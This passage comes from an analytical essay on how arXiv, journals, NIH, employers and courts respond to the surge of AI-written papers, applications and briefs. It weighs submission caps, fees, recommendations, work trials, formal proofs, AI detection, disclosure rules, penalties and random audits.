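| *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* | three papers a year, with at most two desk rejections | January 2027 |
| *The Accounting Review* | eight new papers in any 24 months | already in force |

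Lawford compares a cap with a fee that produces the same amount of reviewing. Suppose every author has ten papers, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and reviewers have time for two papers per author. With a cap of two, authors send their best two, which average about 0.86. With a fee that everybody minds equally, the average is slightly higher, at 0.90, because an author with four excellent papers can send all four.

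Suppose half of the authors mind the fee twice as much as the others because they have less money. The fee needed to limit submissions to an average of two per author then stops the poorer half from submitting anything. The richer half send four papers each, and the average value falls to 0.80. If each author had only four papers to choose from, the poorer half would still send about 1.3 each. So when AI lets everyone write more papers, a fee that holds the reviewing load steady can exclude people who could previously afford to submit.

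These results assume that poorer authors' papers are just as good and that authors can rank their own work. Lawford cites some evidence for the second assumption, an ICML study in which authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did. Authors who overestimate their chances may still know which of their papers is best.

A cap makes people choose which papers to submit only if they have more than it allows. arXiv's limit is 24 papers a year, so most researchers will never have to choose. It mainly stops extreme cases, as intended. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls it a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. The site received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, nearly double the number in September 2024 and about 70% more than in an average month of 2025. Those submissions generated almost 9,000 support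 tickets.

arXiv counts each paper only against the person who submits it, a loophole that the physics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to use by taking turns. The public administration journal counts every listed author, which closes the loophole but may discourage people from working together. Neither kind of cap limits the number of new authors who submit.

Submission limits can also hurt careful researchers. Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv now ties the pace of science to how much its volunteers can moderate, even though someone using AI and lab automation may produce honest results much faster. Rejected papers also count toward the limit. This is fair to the moderators, who spend time on those papers too, but it hurts anyone whose good paper they wrongly reject.

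NIH's cap is stricter. According to Ohio State University's *NIH Policy Update*, it covers new applications, renewals, revisions and resubmissions, and exempts only training and conference grants, so a scientist who improves and resubmits a rejected application has used two of the six. University of Maryland, Baltimore's *NOT-OD-25-132* explains that an application counts toward the year in which NIH's advisory council is due to consider it. More than a year after the cap began, it is hard to find evidence on whether NIH's reviewers now get fewer or better applications.

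Hiring offers a warning about loose caps, since applications per job on Freelancer.com doubled despite the site's monthly limit.

### Closing the door to some kinds of paper

arXiv's October 2025 rule, which requires peer review before it will post review articles and position papers in computer science, is narrower than a cap. 404 Media quotes arXiv's explanation that AI had made papers without new results "fast and easy to write". arXiv described the change as stricter enforcement of existing rules.

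This rule saves arXiv's moderators work by relying on journals' reviewers, who were already short of time. It adds a check by people other than the author, but it treats a careful survey by an unknown researcher the same as an AI-generated one until a journal accepts it, which may take many months.

The rule didn't affect ordinary research papers, The Decoder reports, and total submissions to arXiv kept climbing until arXiv capped them a year later. The totals don't show what happened to review articles and position papers, so we can't tell from them whether the rule achieved its narrower aim.

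### Recommendations

Some signals still work when AI makes writing effortless, because they never depended on the effort of writing. In a column for Knowledge at Wharton, the economist Judd Kessler argues that a letter of recommendation is one of them. Professors who recommend a mediocre student risk employers ignoring their next recommendation, and that risk is the same if AI writes the letter.

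Kessler and Sara Heller tested such letters with people aged 24 or younger who had taken part in New York City's summer jobs program. They randomly chose who could get a letter, had supervisors fill in a short survey about each person, and turned the positive answers into letters. Receiving one raised earnings by an estimated 4.9% over four years.

The supervisors didn't write these letters themselves, so employers can't have learned much from the prose. The useful information was that a supervisor had seen the person work and rated them well. A recommendation is therefore an independent check that takes the employer very little time.

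But the experiment involved young workers with little else to show employers, so an experienced engineer might gain less. Some of the extra earnings may also have come at the expense of applicants without letters. When Kessler advertised a job to some of the participants, only 41% of those with a letter included it.

Recommendations work worst for people who don't know anyone suitable to recommend them. They also depend on the recommender having a reputation to protect and the employer confirming that the recommender exists, since a fake letter is now as easy to write as a real one.

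arXiv has adopted a similar signal. Until January 2026, a first-time submitter needed only an email address from a reputable institution. Now an established arXiv author in the same field has to endorse them, according to Library Learning Space (2026). This costs a well-connected student almost nothing and could stop an independent researcher with a good paper. It was meant to reduce fraud, but no figures seem to be available on whether it has. It clearly didn't stop the growth in submissions, most of which could have come from people who had posted before.

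### Interviews and work trials

Weak applicants are more likely than strong ones to fail a live test. AI interviews, such as the ones Aka and colleagues tested, have the best evidence of any replacement for the application letter, but they may lose their advantage if applicants have good tools for cheating.

It's harder to cheat in an in-person interview, but it takes up the employer's time again. As a compromise, AI could interview everyone, and a person could ask the finalists a few of the same questions face to face. Someone whose answers were much better online would stand out.

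A work trial goes further, because the employer sees a sample of the job. If the employee would be allowed to use AI on the job, the trial should allow it too, since the employer wants to know what the person can do with the tools they will have. If not, somebody has to supervise the trial, because an unsupervised take-home task is nearly as easy to fake as a letter.

Trials are expensive for both sides. If a day's trial costs $300 in wages and supervision, testing 5 finalists costs $1,500, while testing 500 applicants would cost $150,000. So trials can help an employer choose among finalists, but not narrow down the initial pool. They also exclude people who can't take a day off from their current job. On Freelancer.com, a small first job can serve as a paid trial for a newcomer without reviews. But it is hard to find a study that measures how trials compare with other ways of hiring since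 language models spread.

### Ignoring the prose

For scholarly papers, testing the evidence is the equivalent of a work trial. Kostakos proposes splitting each submission into a 1,500-word brief and an appendix of any length. Human reviewers would read only the brief and judge whether the work is worth doing, whether the approach is convincing, and whether the likely gains justify the effort. AI would check the appendix by recalculating the statistics, rerunning the code and querying the data again. The reviewers would get a checklist of the results, and a paper would have to pass both the human review and the AI checks.

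This would save a lot of reading, since 1,500 words take about six minutes. It would also divide the work sensibly, because AI reviewers have been better at finding specific errors than at judging importance. Careless authors would have more trouble too, since polishing a paper's prose doesn't fix broken code.

Kostakos responds to the objection that reviewers would simply reward exciting pitches. He argues that deciding whether a question is worth pursuing is a judgment of substance, and that a seductive brief with nothing behind it would fail verification. His second argument is stronger than his first. A short pitch is the kind of text that AI can make more persuasive, and economists rated the same research higher after a language edit. The prose may still influence reviewers even if they are told to ignore it.

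The checklist also has limits. Many of the formulaic papers on public health data would pass it unless authors had to submit a record of every association they tested. Invented data could pass too, because it can be perfectly consistent.

A shared checklist could also make reviewers less independent of each other. UC Davis' *Fighting Fire with Fire* describes a model in which AI saves reviewers time but makes their judgments more correlated if they all rely on the same AI assessment. If three reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging their scores is only as accurate as averaging 1.5 independent scores. Reviewers could avoid some of this correlation by judging the brief before they see the checklist.

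No venue has adopted the full proposal, which Kostakos calls a deliberately underspecified provocation. He leaves open who would audit the verifying AI. But parts of the proposal are familiar, since *Nature* and *Science* pair short articles with long supplements, and research funders have long judged short pitches.

### Data, code and sources

An editor could require checkable evidence without changing the format of papers. If authors have to supply their data and working code, honest ones mostly have to tidy up files they already have, while someone who never did the analysis has to fake it convincingly. The check also takes reviewers little time if software runs the code.

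The Scholarly Kitchen argues that publishers that measure success by the number of submissions consider it too risky to require data in advance or even to run basic automated checks, because an author might give up and submit elsewhere. But a check that deters careless authors is useful, provided it doesn't deter too many careful ones.

Authors can also check their own work with AI before posting it, as Proofs and Prompts recommends for mathematics papers. The recent fall in detected errors may mean that many already do. That fall is the closest this section comes to a measured effect, but it did not result from a rule.

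Courts could have drafters supply their sources, as Judge Wingate's staff now do by printing the cases they cite. A lawyer who has read the cases can do this in minutes, and nobody can print a nonexistent case without forging it. The check doesn't depend on the AI that wrote the draft, because the text comes from a legal database. Attaching a case doesn't show that it supports the argument, so somebody still has to read it. Wingate hasn't reported any results from the new procedure.

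### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics offers the strictest version of checkable evidence. Lean is a program for writing theorems and their proofs in a formal language. Its kernel, a small core program, tests whether each step of a proof follows from the previous ones by fixed logical rules. Lean rejects the proof if any step fails, no matter who wrote it or how confident it sounds.

Requiring a formal proof in Lean does very well on all three questions. An author can't get a false theorem through without finding a bug in Lean. The kernel's errors are unrelated to a language model's, and checking takes a referee almost no time.

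A referee still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. Suppose the claim is about all networks, but the formal definition of "network" accidentally covers only trivial ones. Lean would accept a correct proof of this nearly empty theorem. Reading the definitions is much quicker than reading the whole proof, but it takes an expert, as does deciding whether the theorem is interesting.

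Writing a formal proof used to be extremely laborious. In December 2020, the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for help checking a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen, because he wasn't completely sure of the argument. Volunteers finished translating the proof into Lean in July 2022. AI has made this kind of translation much easier, which helps careful authors but doesn't make false theorems provable. Nobody seems to have measured how much referee time a journal would save by requiring formal proofs, and most fields outside mathematics and computing have no equivalent.

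### Detecting AI

All of these remedies can work even if no one knows whether AI wrote something. Trying to detect AI text makes sense mainly if such text is a good sign of careless work, or if the institution has banned AI.

If *Organization Science* had automatically rejected every paper whose abstract scored above 30% for AI writing, it would have turned away 1,190 of 4,715 papers, about a quarter of the load. But that rule would also have rejected about 55 papers that the editors invited authors to revise, or 11% of all such invitations. That is a large loss, and the lighter load wouldn't last, because authors would soon learn to rewrite their abstracts.

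It would be safer to use the score to decide which papers an editor reads first, much as Clarke does with suspicious stories. Even that requires a detector that works on the kind of text being checked, and it is doubtful that detectors work on court complaints.

### Disclosure

Disclosure rules give applicants a reason to hide their use of AI. Recruiters rate a good letter higher when they know a person wrote it, so an applicant who admits using AI can expect a lower rating, while one who keeps quiet usually isn't caught. The rule therefore hurts honest applicants more than dishonest ones, whereas a good signal does the reverse.

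It is hard to tell how many people follow disclosure rules. More than a quarter of recent arXiv papers in the mathematics study acknowledged AI use, but nobody knows how many of the others used it without saying so. Outright bans on AI use have worked badly. More than half of the 2025 applicants in Isley and colleagues' study apparently broke one.

Some institutions require scientists to sign a statement about their use of AI. NIH won't treat an application as original if AI substantially developed it. The University of California, San Francisco, therefore makes scientists certify that none of their sections is "substantially developed by AI", according to its *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*. Misuse such as invented citations can lead to a misconduct review or the loss of a grant. A false signature makes punishment easier to justify, but people can disagree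 about what "substantially" means, and no measurement of the requirement's effect is available.

Disclosure is still useful for research and for interpreting results. It just can't do much screening.

### Monitoring reviewers

Editors can also use AI detection on reviewers. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) presents a model in which this leads to an unexpected bargain between editors and authors.

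In the model, authors compete by polishing their papers, but the journal accepts the same share however much they all polish, so the effort is wasted. Polish influences only reviewers who read the paper themselves. Once AI can write a plausible report, many people who used to decline invitations to review accept them and let AI do the work. The editor then gets less information from the reports, but authors are better off because they spend less effort on polishing, which no longer gains them much.

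In the main example, only one report in eight is genuine after this change, or 100 out of 800. If a detector removes 60% of the other 700, the editor is left with 380 reports, and the genuine share rises from 12.5% to 26%. But careful reading then matters more again, so authors go back to polishing and end up worse off. To make up for this, the editor accepts a larger share of papers, which Hakobyan describes as buying the right to monitor. Even the best policy in the model doesn't bring the journal back to where it was before AI.

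The bargain assumes that reforms mustn't leave authors worse off than they are with inattentive reviewers. Hakobyan defends this as political realism, but a prestigious journal could probably monitor its reviewers without offering anything in return, and many authors would like their papers read properly. The model also treats AI reports as pure noise, although real ones find many errors, and assumes that its detector never discards a genuine report.

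There is no evidence yet that journals have loosened their standards for this reason. ICML punished reviewers for breaking a ban they had agreed to in advance, and did so without any such bargain.

### Penalties for unchecked work

Liability lets people use AI but penalizes them for failing to check its output. On arXiv, authors risk a year's suspension if they submit a paper containing "incontrovertible evidence" that nobody checked what the AI wrote, CERN Courier (2026) reports. Such evidence includes invented references and comments that a model left in the text, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers.

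Careful authors can easily avoid this penalty, because they only have to read their own paper and look up its references. Finding violations is harder. A critic quoted in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) supports the aim but doubts that arXiv's staff can enforce the policy on such a scale. Software could look up references, but it would miss real papers cited for claims they don't support. Submissions to arXiv reached a record after the policy began, but that doesn't show whether fewer papers contained invented references.

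Courts have more experience with penalties. A calculation shows why those penalties might not be working well. Suppose checking every citation in a brief takes a lawyer two hours, worth $400. If 10% of unchecked briefs contain an invented case, and somebody notices half of those, skipping the check carries a 5% risk of punishment. A lawyer who cares only about money will then skip the check unless the penalty is above $8,000. If software caught every invented case, anything above $4,000 would be enough.

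In the Aberdeen dispute, being removed from the case probably hurt the four lawyers more than their fines did. Courts keep finding fabricated citations, but this doesn't prove that sanctions fail, because nobody knows how many there would have been without the threat of sanctions.

Sanctions also work differently on people who represent themselves. Unlike lawyers, they have no license or future clients to lose, and they may not have the money to pay a fine or know that their citations are invented. A free tool that checks citations at filing would probably do more good for them than a penalty afterward.

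### Random audits

An institution that can't check every submission thoroughly could check a few at random. Suppose a conference accepts 4,000 papers and a thorough check takes ten hours. Checking them all would take 40,000 hours, while checking 200 would take 2,000. Each author would face a 5% chance of being checked, so to deter careless work, the penalty would have to be at least 20 times what the author saved by it.

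The audits would also measure how well ordinary review works. If auditors found a serious error in 10 of the 200 papers, the true rate would probably be between about 3% and 9%. Databases of known fabrications can't provide such an estimate, because they contain only the cases that somebody noticed.

Audits are fairer if the penalty depends on whether the author took reasonable care, since careful researchers make mistakes too. The auditors should also use a different method from the original review, such as rerunning the experiment, or they may miss the same errors. Published results from random audits of this kind are hard to find, though they would also help to test most of the other remedies.

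### The federal courts' stalled rules

US federal courts have struggled to write rules for AI. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that the effort has been slowed by worries about burdening lawyers, disagreement over how to define AI, and technology that changes faster than rules can be written. Officials are moving toward shelving the project.

Any rule that singles out AI has to define it, which is hard now that ordinary legal search tools and word processors include AI. Rule 11 doesn't need a definition, because its duty to check the law applies whatever tools the signer used. Courts could make that duty easier to enforce by requiring a link to every cited opinion, so that software could test the links before a judge or an opponent spends time on the brief.
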